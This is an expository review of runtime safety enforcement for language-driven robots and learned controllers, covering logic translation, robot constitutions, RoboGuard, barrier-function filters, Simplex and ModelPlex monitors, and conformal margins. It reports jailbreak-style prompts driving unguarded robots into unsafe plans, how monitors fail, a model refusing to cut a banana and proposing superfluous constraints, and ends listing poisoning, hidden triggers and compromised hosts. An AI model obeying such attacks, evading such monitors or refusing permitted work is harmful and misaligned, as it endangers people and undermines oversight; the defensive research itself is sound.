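Such rules matter because more robots now take instructions in words. In some, a large language model plans the task and calls ready-made skills such as "go to the kitchen". In others, a *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a sentence and outputs motor commands directly. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can manipulate language-driven robots, including commercial ones, into dangerous behaviour.

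### From a sentence to a motor command

Suppose a robot arm tidies a desk, and its owner tells it, "When you're holding a drink, never move over the laptop." That sentence must be translated several times before it can constrain the motors, and each translation can lose part of what the owner meant.

| Link | Result for this rule | How meaning gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | a condition (holding a drink) and a ban (being over the laptop) | the owner also meant soup |
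| Object recognition | a full glass in the hand, a laptop at a certain place | clear water looks like an empty glass, or a newspaper covers the laptop |
| Formal predicate | "drink" and "over", each true or false at every moment | the formula applies at the wrong times, or "over" ends 20 cm above the keys |
| Enforced action | a limit on how the hand may move near the laptop | the filter tracks the hand while the elbow knocks over a second glass |

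The formula is the easiest of these to check on paper. Let $\text{drink}$ be true when the robot is holding a drink, and $\text{over}$ when its hand is above the laptop. In linear temporal logic, where G means "now and at every later step", the owner's rule is

$$G(\text{drink} \rightarrow \neg\text{over}).$$

A translator could plausibly write this instead:

$$\text{drink} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{over}.$$

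Without the outer G, the condition refers only to the first moment. If the robot's hand is empty when the monitor starts, the formula is already satisfied, and the robot may carry water over the laptop all afternoon. Another slip is too strict:

$$G(\text{drink} \rightarrow G\,\neg\text{over}).$$

Once the robot has held a glass, it may never reach over the laptop again, even to dust the lid. The table shows whether two runs that begin with an empty hand satisfy each formula.

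| Run | Correct formula | Outer G missing | Extra inner G |
|---|---|---|---|
| picks up water and passes over the laptop | breach | allowed | breach |
| carries water round the laptop, puts it down, then dusts the lid | allowed | allowed | breach |

All three formulas are grammatical, so a method that forces a language model to produce valid logic, as in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025), can't tell them apart by grammar alone. Such mistakes occur in practice. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) tested the existing translator Lang2LTL and found many wrong formulas even where it matched the words to the right objects.

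Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free text generation with a set of questions that have pre-defined answers. A classifier answers them, which suits a robot with little computing power, and the team reports that it can handle statements and time patterns that are new to it. A wrong answer would still give a well-formed formula, but with the wrong meaning. Scoring translation separately from planning therefore helps, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) does on 150 instructions in five real environments.

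### Written principles for the model itself

The simplest design is a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that the designer places at the start of the model's prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes generating one from pictures of homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator drew it in. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, plus rules to exclude the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Later, a model invented cases where a rule gave the wrong result and amended the rule to cover them.

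They also built the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on the same kind of edited pictures, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas. The model receives a situation and an instruction, then judges whether the instruction violates its constitution. The score is the percentage of its judgements that match people's, so random guessing gives about 50%. In a second mode, the model is prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good.

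| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3 per cent in the abstract is an average over both modes. In normal use, the best constitution gained only about four points over no constitution. Even that comparison favours the constitution, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because the model without one had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable.

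The gain under reversed values is much larger, but the prompt in that mode also told the model to follow its constitution strictly, which a real attacker is unlikely to add. The result is better evidence that detailed rules rely less on the model's own sense of good and bad. Reversing the model's values changes what "be a good person" means to it, but not what "do not exit the fenced area" means.

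The best constitution is detailed but long, at about 298,000 characters. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3 per cent.

Rules can also fail when they are read literally. In a live trial, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Similarly, a robot that took "Do not put liquid near electronics" literally could never fill an electric kettle. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense, but a designer cannot prove that a model will apply it correctly.

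A constitution is not a hard constraint, because it is more input to the same network and nothing forces the network's output to comply with it. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are not meant for deployments that need safety guarantees. They sketch, but did not build, a separate, guarded module that would check commands before they reach the robot's body.

Six months later, several of the same researchers released a second version of the benchmark. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found that three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of written scenarios. The models did much worse when they had to apply a stated limit to a picture. In one prompt, the researchers told the model that its robot could lift 10 kg per arm and nothing over 20 kg, then asked it to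 point to the objects the robot could handle. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 per cent of 164 such tasks. Small, fast models, which suit a robot's on-board computer, generally scored lower than large ones across the benchmark.

Those models date from September 2025 and later ones may have improved, but recent work still reports weaknesses. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites a laboratory benchmark on which general models' safety performance fell by an average of 32.0 per cent in high-risk situations such as handling chemical reagents. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that rule-following tests and yes-or-no answers do not adequately measure whether a model understands a hazard. In their 1,632 tasks, a model must choose the right kind of response, name the risk and propose a workable way to handle it. It gets credit for a complete decision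 only if it passes every check that applies.

### Translation into logic, with the check outside the planner

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues built, leaves the planning model alone and checks its plans. The designer writes general rules once. Their experiments used three: respect privacy, physically harm nobody, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot drives, it builds a map that lists regions and the objects in them. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies each rule to the current map and writes a formula. If the map shows a person in region 4, the formula might be

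$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_4).$$

RoboGuard joins these formulas with "and", converts the result into an automaton, and runs the planner's proposed steps through it. If the automaton accepts the plan, RoboGuard sends it to the robot unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output obeys the formulas whatever the planner proposes. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the formulas express the designer's rules, and the experiments show how much this matters.

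The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Each behaviour was tested with ten wordings in three simulated settings, giving 210 trials per condition. When prompts were designed to defeat the planner's own refusals, the unguarded robot carried out unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of trials and the guarded robot in 2.3 per cent. The guarded robot's rate rose to 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see the guard's internal state. The guard blocked none of the safe tasks.

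On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of prompt succeeded in all 35 attempts without the guard and in none with it. If the 35 trials with the guard were independent, seeing no guard failures would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in 12. The trials used five wordings for each of seven behaviours, so they provide less information than 35 independent trials would.

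The remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. The second language model had to recognise, for instance, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the model was not told to reason step by step before writing a formula, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. The checking procedure was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the second model's formulas.

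RoboGuard depends just as much on the robot's map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find and hit a person. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no one to protect and allowed the robot to explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a formula and blocked the robot's approach. If the software had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would have had no formula to enforce.

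RoboGuard would also have trouble with the drink and the laptop, because its basic statements describe whole commands, such as going to a region, and are too coarse to describe the path of a hand across a desk. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable when a robot's safety depends on its dynamics.

### Scene labels turned into geometric limits

A *semantic safety filter* works at the level of the hand's motion. In Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, a robot arm builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 camera images with depth and gives each object a label. The filter then asks a language model about each object in turn. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are:

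- the cup must not be above the laptop;
- the hand should approach the laptop with caution;
- the hand should not rotate freely.

To turn "above the laptop" into a region, the software copies the measured points of the laptop, lifts the copy out of the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape round both sets of points. In one simple version, with the shape's centre as the origin,

$$g(x,y,z) = \left(\frac{x}{a}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{y}{b}\right)^4 + \left(\frac{z}{c}\right)^4.$$

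Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are half the shape's width, depth and height. The value of $g$ is less than 1 inside the forbidden region, so $h = g - 1$ can serve as the control barrier function for the arm's filter.

Suppose the laptop measures 36 by 26 cm, and the designer sets $a$ to 20 cm and $b$ to 15 cm, leaving 2 cm to spare along each edge. Halfway up the shape, a cup 25 cm to the side of the centre has $g$ = 2.4 and may pass. At 10 cm, $g$ is 0.06 and the cup is deep in the forbidden region. Directly above the laptop's corner, 18 cm across and 13 cm back from the centre, $g$ is 1.22. The filter would let the cup pass over this corner, even though the sentence and the labels are correct, because the shape's corners are rounded. Raising the exponents from 4 to 8 lowers $g$ there to 0.75, so the filter would block the cup.

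Brunke and colleagues implement "caution" as a limit on how fast $h$ may fall. In one demonstration, they reduced the limit from $h^2$ to $h^2/4$, so the cup approached the boundary more slowly. The instruction about rotation most directly prevents a spill, but their filter treats it as a penalty rather than a hard constraint, because a strict limit could leave the optimisation without a solution.

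They tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered by remote control, with 40 runs per method. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, the unfiltered commands broke a constraint in 59.4 per cent of time steps. An ordinary collision filter only reduced this to 41.9 per cent, because it does not treat the empty space above a keyboard as an obstacle. The semantic filter had no violations in any run.

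That count used the constraints the filter itself was enforcing, so it could not reveal a missing or mistaken one. A separate test checked the language model's choices on more than 50 constraints with known answers. The model found 99 per cent of the correct constraints, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were correct. It therefore erred mostly on the side of caution, by proposing superfluous constraints, each of which can cause false interventions. When the researchers asked for all the constraints in a single prompt, the figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. They had also adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the results might be worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

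### Constraint layers for vision-language-action models

By late 2025 researchers were adding similar filters to general-purpose robot models. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to name the most critical obstacle. Other software locates that obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a barrier function keeps the robot's hand outside the ellipsoid. The filter calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step.

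The evaluation used 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects in the arm's way. With the full range of motion, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects in front of its target.

A theorem in the same paper guarantees that the hand will never hit the obstacle, assuming that the software has identified the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Collisions still occurred in nearly a third of the filtered episodes, and Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to failures of those assumptions. The filter also leaves the rest of the arm unconstrained, so the elbow can still hit something. Sometimes the arm avoided the obstacle but ended up higher than in most of its training data, and the model then behaved erratically and failed the task.

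A vision-language model is too slow to consult at every step, so filters of this type usually identify obstacles once, at the start of an episode. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of this with moving obstacles. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the robot arm collided in about 76 per cent of episodes without a filter, and in 71 per cent with a filter that used the obstacles' starting positions. With their own filter, which updates the positions at every step, the arm collided in 27 per cent.

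The filter saves time by reading signals inside the vision-language-action model that show which object the arm is about to approach, and it treats everything else as an obstacle. But this makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to check. If the model wrongly directs the arm toward the laptop, the filter treats the laptop as the target and stops protecting it.

Both filters only prevent collisions, so neither would stop a robot from holding a glass of water five centimetres above a keyboard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) returns to rules in words, with one filter that accepts the constraint as a sentence. In tests, the filter treated a hazardous object differently from a harmless one instead of avoiding everything. The paper claims that the filter enforces the stated constraint "to a meaningful extent", which is much weaker than a guarantee.

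*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds barrier constraints into the process that generates the robot's actions. This could produce smoother behaviour than correcting each action afterwards. However, the check runs inside the learned controller's software, so a designer who expects tampering would still want a separate enforcer after the controller.

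### Foundation models as checked assistants

In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose a stricter division of labour. Foundation models may interpret scenes, extract requirements from documents and draft specifications, but they should not directly control the machine. Everything they produce is only a candidate until something else has checked it. While the machine runs, a Simplex monitor and switch supervise the learned controller.

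TARGET is a system that tests automated driving against traffic law. A language model translates each regulation into a small, restricted language. Conventional software checks the result, then builds a simulated traffic scene from it. The restricted language limits what the model can write and lets an engineer trace each test back to the regulation.

For generated specifications, they list checks of syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, traceability to a requirement, and agreement with observed behaviour. The faulty drink formula would pass the first three, because it is grammatical, its terms are the right kind, and the robot can satisfy it. It would probably agree with recordings of normal operation too, since it forbids so little. Someone would have to compare it with the owner's sentence to find the fault, or try a run that ought to fail, such as picking up water and carrying it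 over the laptop. Checking therefore makes translation safer only if it includes examples of forbidden behaviour that did not come from the model that did the translation.

The main objection to the proposal is that a learned component produces the symbolic description of the scene. If a network labels a full glass as empty, even flawless logic starts from a false premise. Zheng and colleagues concede that sensor noise, partial views and unfamiliar conditions make the symbols uncertain, and that perception alone can't remove this uncertainty.

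They reply that a designer should treat the description as a boundary where assumptions can be seen and tested, never as unquestionable truth. Along with "empty glass", the perception component should report its evidence, its uncertainty, how long the observation remains valid, and the conditions under which its reports are reliable. When those conditions fail, it should report "unknown" so that the monitor can respond, for example by treating the glass as full.

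This improves on a network that goes straight from pixels to motor commands, because an engineer can test the "empty glass" output separately. But it protects the laptop only when the network's uncertainty estimate is sound. If the network were confidently wrong about the glass, it would not output "unknown", and the enforcer would let the robot carry the water over the keyboard. Measured error bounds can help, but only under the conditions in which they were measured. Zheng and colleagues present an agenda and have not tested the whole arrangement on a machine.

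## When the enforcer's model or sensors are wrong

If a robot carries water over a keyboard because a network labelled the glass as empty, its rule is sound but its input is wrong. The quarry drone can fail the same way with much simpler inputs. Its enforcer reads a distance and a speed, and uses a model in which the drone brakes at 5 m/s². If the distance reading is 2 metres too long, a drone flying at 20 m/s that starts braking at an indicated 40 metres stops 2 metres beyond the fence. If the speed sensor shows 20 m/s when the drone is flying at 21, the drone needs 44.1 metres to stop and overshoots by about 4 metres. Neither failure involves an attack or an error in the proof.

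Reachability, barrier functions and predictive filters all need a mathematical model of the machine, and Wabersich and colleagues count deriving and verifying that model among the most time-consuming parts of the design. Their tutorial assumes that the filter can measure the machine's state directly. Hsu and colleagues explain that, without this assumption, a filter can track every state consistent with its readings so far and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

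### Margins for bounded errors

The simplest remedy is to widen the worst-case margin, which already allows for a tailwind, so that it also covers errors in the readings. The table shows where the drone has to start braking when its instruments read 20 m/s.

| Error allowed for | Assumed limit | Braking starts at an indicated |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.0 m |
| distance reading | 2 m | 42.0 m |
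| speed reading | 0.5 m/s | 42.0 m |
| tailwind | 1 m/s² less braking | 50.0 m |
| all three | as above | 54.5 m |

The combined margin is slightly larger than the sum of the separate ones, because extra speed adds more stopping distance when the brakes are weaker. It is also sized for the case where all three errors reach their limits at once in the harmful direction, which will rarely happen.

A filter can reduce the margin if it learns about conditions during flight. *LBA-CBF* (2026) does this with a bank of up to 250,000 candidate models, which might differ in wind, payload or tyre grip. The filter ranks them by how well they predicted the machine's recent motion, and accepts a command only if it satisfies the barrier condition under all the best-fitting ones. A tolerance sets how many models the filter considers, from the single best fit to the whole bank. In simulation, the filter brought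 a quadrotor safely to its goal from every random starting point. The hardware tests included a small drone whose swinging payload suddenly came off, and a model race car on surfaces with different grip.

The guarantee holds only if at least one retained model represents the real machine accurately enough for safety. Recent motion may not be enough to identify that model. A car cruising at constant speed moves much the same way on dry and icy roads, and the difference appears when it brakes hard. If the designer sets a tight tolerance, the enforcer could therefore discard the icy-road model just before it is needed.

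### Checking that reality still matches the model

A margin protects the drone only while the errors stay within their limits, so something should check that they do. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive this check from the safety proof itself. Their example is a water tank with a maximum level $m$. The controller chooses an inflow $f$, which is negative when the tank drains, and chooses again within $T$ seconds. If $x$ is the current level, the model allows

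$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{T},$$

so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Between decisions the level changes at the rate $f$.

Let $\alpha$ stand for one round of this model, a decision followed by the flow of water, and $\alpha^*$ for any number of rounds. The safety proof establishes

$$\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\psi,$$

which means that if the tank starts in an acceptable state ($\varphi$), every possible run of the model ends with the level between 0 and $m$ ($\psi$). The runtime check asks a different question: could at least one run of the model have turned the previous reading into the present one? If so, the proof covers what has just happened.

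A computer on board could not search through all the runs of a model in time. A theorem prover therefore reduces the question beforehand to plain arithmetic. With $x^-$ for the previous level and $t$ for the time since then, the result for the tank is

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x^-}{T}, \qquad x = x^- + f\,t, \qquad x^- \ge 0,\ x \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le T.$$

An engineer could write these conditions by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer show how easy it is to make a mistake. For instance, the model resets its clock to zero in each round, so someone reading it quickly might wrongly require $t = 0$ in the check. In practice, the second condition also needs some tolerance, because no sensor reading will match the predicted level exactly.

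ModelPlex uses three monitors that act before the tank overflows. Checking only whether the level is below $m$ would be simpler, but it would detect the problem only once the tank was already overflowing. Suppose the tank holds at most 50 litres, contains 49, and gets a new decision every 2 seconds.

- The *controller monitor* compares each decision with the model. The model allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres a second, so the monitor rejects a command of 0.8 and substitutes a safe one.
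- The *model monitor* compares readings with predictions. If a worn valve lets in 0.6 litres a second instead of the commanded 0.5, the level reaches 50.2 and the monitor detects the mismatch, but the tank has overflowed.
- The *prediction monitor* guards against that case by assuming a limit on the mismatch. If the valve may exceed its setting by 0.1 litres a second, the monitor rejects any command above 0.4.

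A model monitor could detect that the quarry drone is carrying a heavier camera that nobody entered in the software. Half a second of full braking from 20 m/s should slow the drone to 17.5 m/s, but with the heavier camera it is still flying at 18 m/s. The drone has room to slow down and land if the monitor detects this during a turn in the middle of the quarry, but 41 metres from the fence it is too late, because the fallback's proof also assumed braking at 5 m/s². Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee a safe fallback only if the real machine stays within a known distance of the model. Without such a limit, their monitors still detect deviations at each reading, but the response is only a best effort.

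According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors work like Simplex monitors but also check the machine's physical behaviour against the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends them to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

### Measurement errors in the barrier condition

A barrier filter limits how quickly the safety margin $h$ may shrink, and it computes both the margin and its rate of change from the estimated state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition to allow for an error in that estimate. If $\hat{x}$ is the estimate and $\epsilon$ the largest possible error, a simple form of their condition is

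$$\frac{dh}{dt}(\hat{x},u) - \epsilon\,\big(A + B\,\lVert u\rVert\big) \ge -\gamma\,h(\hat{x}).$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ bound how much the terms of the ordinary condition can change per unit of error. The size of the command, $\lVert u\rVert$, appears because an error in the filter's estimate of a command's effect does more harm when the command is strong. When $\epsilon = 0$, the formula becomes the ordinary barrier condition.

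With a top speed of 20 m/s for the drone, $\gamma = 1$ per second, and a combined error of at most 1 in distance and speed (in metres and metres per second), $A$ is about 5.1 and $B$ is 0.2. At an estimated 60 metres and 20 m/s, the ordinary filter lets the drone hold its speed, while the robust filter makes it brake at about 1.35 m/s². Below about 46 metres at that speed, even full braking fails the robust condition, although the drone could still stop from every state consistent with the reading. The designer then has to use a different barrier function or let the solver relax the condition, which gives up the guarantee.

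The robust filter was tested on a simulated Segway that had to stay nearly upright. When the measured tilt was shifted by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier filter let the machine leave its safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside. In a second test, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and tilt, and again only the robust filter kept the machine in its safe set. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the filter assumed, so that run fell slightly outside the theorem's conditions.

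Obtaining $\epsilon$ is the hard part. The theorem requires an error limit that holds for every image the camera could take, whereas machine-learning analysis usually concerns average error. For one class of models, Dean and colleagues relate the limit to the density of training data. Part of the error falls with the square root of the number of training images from nearby states, so halving that part takes four times as many images. They recommend collecting the most data where the filter can tolerate the least error. They leave limits for complex learned perception to future work.

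### Obstacles that the network misses

A limit on position error doesn't help when a network fails to report an obstacle at all. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

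They remedy this by adding a second, simpler detector with a much smaller task. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which parts of the road are occupied, but not whether an obstacle is a lorry or a cow. An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. An older geometric algorithm can do this task by grouping lidar points, taking about 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of a small on-board computer.

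Since the algorithm contains no trained network, the team could work out when it must succeed. It detects any obstacle whose height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy

$$y \ge ax + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. This rule leads to a speed limit. Suppose $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1 metres. The detector then finds an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 64 km/h. If the safety standard also covers obstacles 30 centimetres high, the detection distance falls to 20 metres and the speed limit to about 43 km/h.

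While the car drives, the safety layer compares the network's detections with those of a simple detector and stops the car if the network has missed something dangerous. The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The simple detector can't distinguish lanes, so the safety layer may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side.

### Letting the safety layer use a network's output

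*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to avoid these unnecessary stops. When the safety layer finds a missed obstacle, it first sends the location to the learned planner and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. This is safe because the safety layer checks whatever the planner proposes.

Passing information from unverified components to the trusted safety layer needs more care, since safety designs normally forbid that layer from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a diagram in which arrows show where a fault in one component can spread. The safety layer may use a network's output only if no path of arrows connects that network with the obstacle detector. It may not use the output of a component that supplies the detector, such as image preprocessing,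 because one fault there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss a lorry.

They chose lane detection as the permitted input. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores all others. They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and situation. To make the learned driver miss a parked obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road.

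| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

The car never hit the obstacle in the next lane. The learned driver in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the team tested the request for a new plan separately, using a different planner and simulator. In that test, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Braking alone would have left it stopped.

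The rise from one completed route to seven is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample. But ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, so the case for safety has to rest on the proof. The proof assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues compare assuming correct lane detection to the usual assumption that the brakes work, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway.

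But their own formulas show a cost when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault makes the car's behaviour unsafe directly, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is $f_1$ under Perception Simplex and

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

under Synergistic Simplex. With $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, it rises from 20 to 56 per cent. The paper calls the increase marginal, which is true only if $f_2 f_3$ is small. In the experiment both outputs also came from a single network reading the same camera and lidar. Low sun could spoil both at once, even though no arrow leads from one to the other.

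### Conformal prediction and learned filters

Some filters are themselves neural networks, trained to approximate a reachability value function that is too large to compute. A designer can't bound their errors by analysis, but can measure them. *Conformal prediction* turns the measured errors into a safety margin that holds with a stated probability, without assuming anything about how the network works.

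Suppose a network estimates the drone's distance from the fence, and an engineer records one error from each of 99 flights. She sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next flight is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 90 per cent. If that error is 1.8 metres, the engineer adds 1.8 metres to the margin. In general, with $n$ recorded errors and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, she takes the error in place

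$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

For a miss rate of one in a million, the formula gives a position past the end of the list unless she has recorded at least 999,999 errors.

The argument holds only if the old and new errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from successive moments of one flight are not exchangeable, because an error caused by glare persists from one image to the next. A wet day after 99 dry ones also breaks the assumption. The 90 per cent figure is an average over situations, so the margin might hold nearly always over gravel but seldom over standing water.

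*Adaptive conformal inference* drops exchangeability and corrects the margin as it goes. After each step the method checks whether the last error exceeded the margin, sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if it did and 0 if not, and updates a working miss rate:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

A lower working rate gives a larger margin. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a learning rate $\lambda$ of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the rate stays level when one step in five is a miss. If the working rate starts at 0.2, the proportion of misses after $T$ steps lies within $17/T$ of the target. This bound is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100, so misses can be frequent early on.

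*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to decide when to switch to a backup. Its Adaptive Conformal Filtering predicts how safe the task controller's next action will be, then compares that prediction with the network's assessment after the action. If recent predictions have overestimated safety, the filter requires a higher predicted safety before the task controller can act. After enough such errors, it switches to the backup whatever the prediction.

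In the first test, a simulated car had to steer round two obstacles using overhead pictures. The networks were trained on a car with constant speed and exact steering. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of roughly 600, on which the learned safety value fell below its threshold.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
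| disturbed speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| disturbed steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| both disturbed | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals, but the result was less favourable on a second, harder task. At the strictest setting, the adaptive filter reduced such steps to 19.9 per thousand, from 140.1 with a fixed threshold. However, the car reached an average of 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no filter.

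Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits the long-run share of steps on which the task controller's action turns out worse than predicted, as measured by the learned safety value. This measure comes from the same network whose errors prompted the method, and the reported violations are not counts of collisions. The backup is also learned and has no certificate of its own. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) applies conformal margins to adaptive cruise control. For 20 steps after an unusually large prediction error, its filter does not narrow its set of candidates.

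### From one step to a whole mission

Suppose a filter fails with a chance of one in a million at each step and runs ten times a second. An hour's flight has 36,000 steps, and if they are independent the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{36{,}000} \approx 3.5\%.$$

After 20 hours the risk is about 51 per cent. To cut the risk of a one-hour flight to one in a million, the designer would need a per-step risk of about one in 36 billion.

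In practice, failures at different steps are not independent. If the one-in-a-million figure holds at every step, dependence can't raise the chance of a failure during the flight above 3.6 per cent, the sum over all steps. It usually lowers that chance, because failures cluster. If each failure lasts 100 steps, the same per-step figure means about one affected flight in 2,800, but the filter is then out of action for ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second. A drone might get through the shorter failure unharmed, but in ten seconds at 20 m/s it travels 200 metres.

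The average can also hide conditions in which the filter fails often. Suppose one flight in a thousand meets fog, and the filter fails on one step in a thousand in fog and never otherwise. The average is again one failure in a million steps. But a drone that flies for an hour in fog is practically certain to have a failure, and so is each of the fifty drones an operator might launch that morning.

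Dependence between failures causes the largest errors in estimates of the per-step failure probability. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand steps, a designer who assumes the misses are independent will calculate that both miss it once in a million steps. If fog causes both misses, the true rate is close to one in a thousand.

### Has the verification only moved?

A sceptic could say that the designer has gained little, because she couldn't verify the learned controller and now has to verify a model, several sensors and a list of error limits instead. Mitsch and Platzer concede the dependence on the model, writing that "all bets are off" if the real system doesn't fit it.

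The enforcer's model and sensors are smaller things to check than a learned controller. An engineer can measure the drone's braking on a test field in an afternoon, repeat the test with each payload, and compare the results with every later flight. The simple obstacle detector has a rule with only two constants. A monitor can also detect a false assumption about braking by comparing the assumed value with the measured one, but no comparable check exists for a network's weights. Small omissions can still be harmful. The proof for the delivery robot that strayed more than 11 metres from its path omitted only wheel slip, motor delay and similar effects.

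How much an enforcer reduces the verification problem depends on the constraint. To enforce a fence, it needs position, speed and braking, which leaves much less to verify than the original problem. Avoiding unknown obstacles also leaves less to verify, but it requires a speed limit, and the proof still does not cover moving traffic. To enforce "never carry a drink over the laptop", the enforcer has to recognise drinks and laptops, which takes a network much like the one it supervises, so most of the verification problem remains. Designers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a constraint that is easier to measure. A low speed limit throughout a yard where people work requires only a speed sensor and a map, while a rule to slow down near people requires a detector that finds every person.

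## When the learned component has been corrupted by an attacker

An engineer can measure how far off a speed sensor usually is, but those measurements don't help against an attacker, who chooses both the error and the moment. An attacker can also go after the learned controller itself, in several ways:

- *Poisoned training data.* The attacker adds or alters training examples, and the network learns to behave wrongly in some situations.
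- *A hidden trigger.* The network behaves normally until its input contains a pattern that the attacker chose, such as the tarpaulins in the quarry. Either poisoned data or altered weights can plant a trigger.
- *Manipulated inputs.* The network is intact, but the attacker changes what it receives.
- *A compromised host.* The attacker takes over the computer that runs the network and can replace its output with any command.

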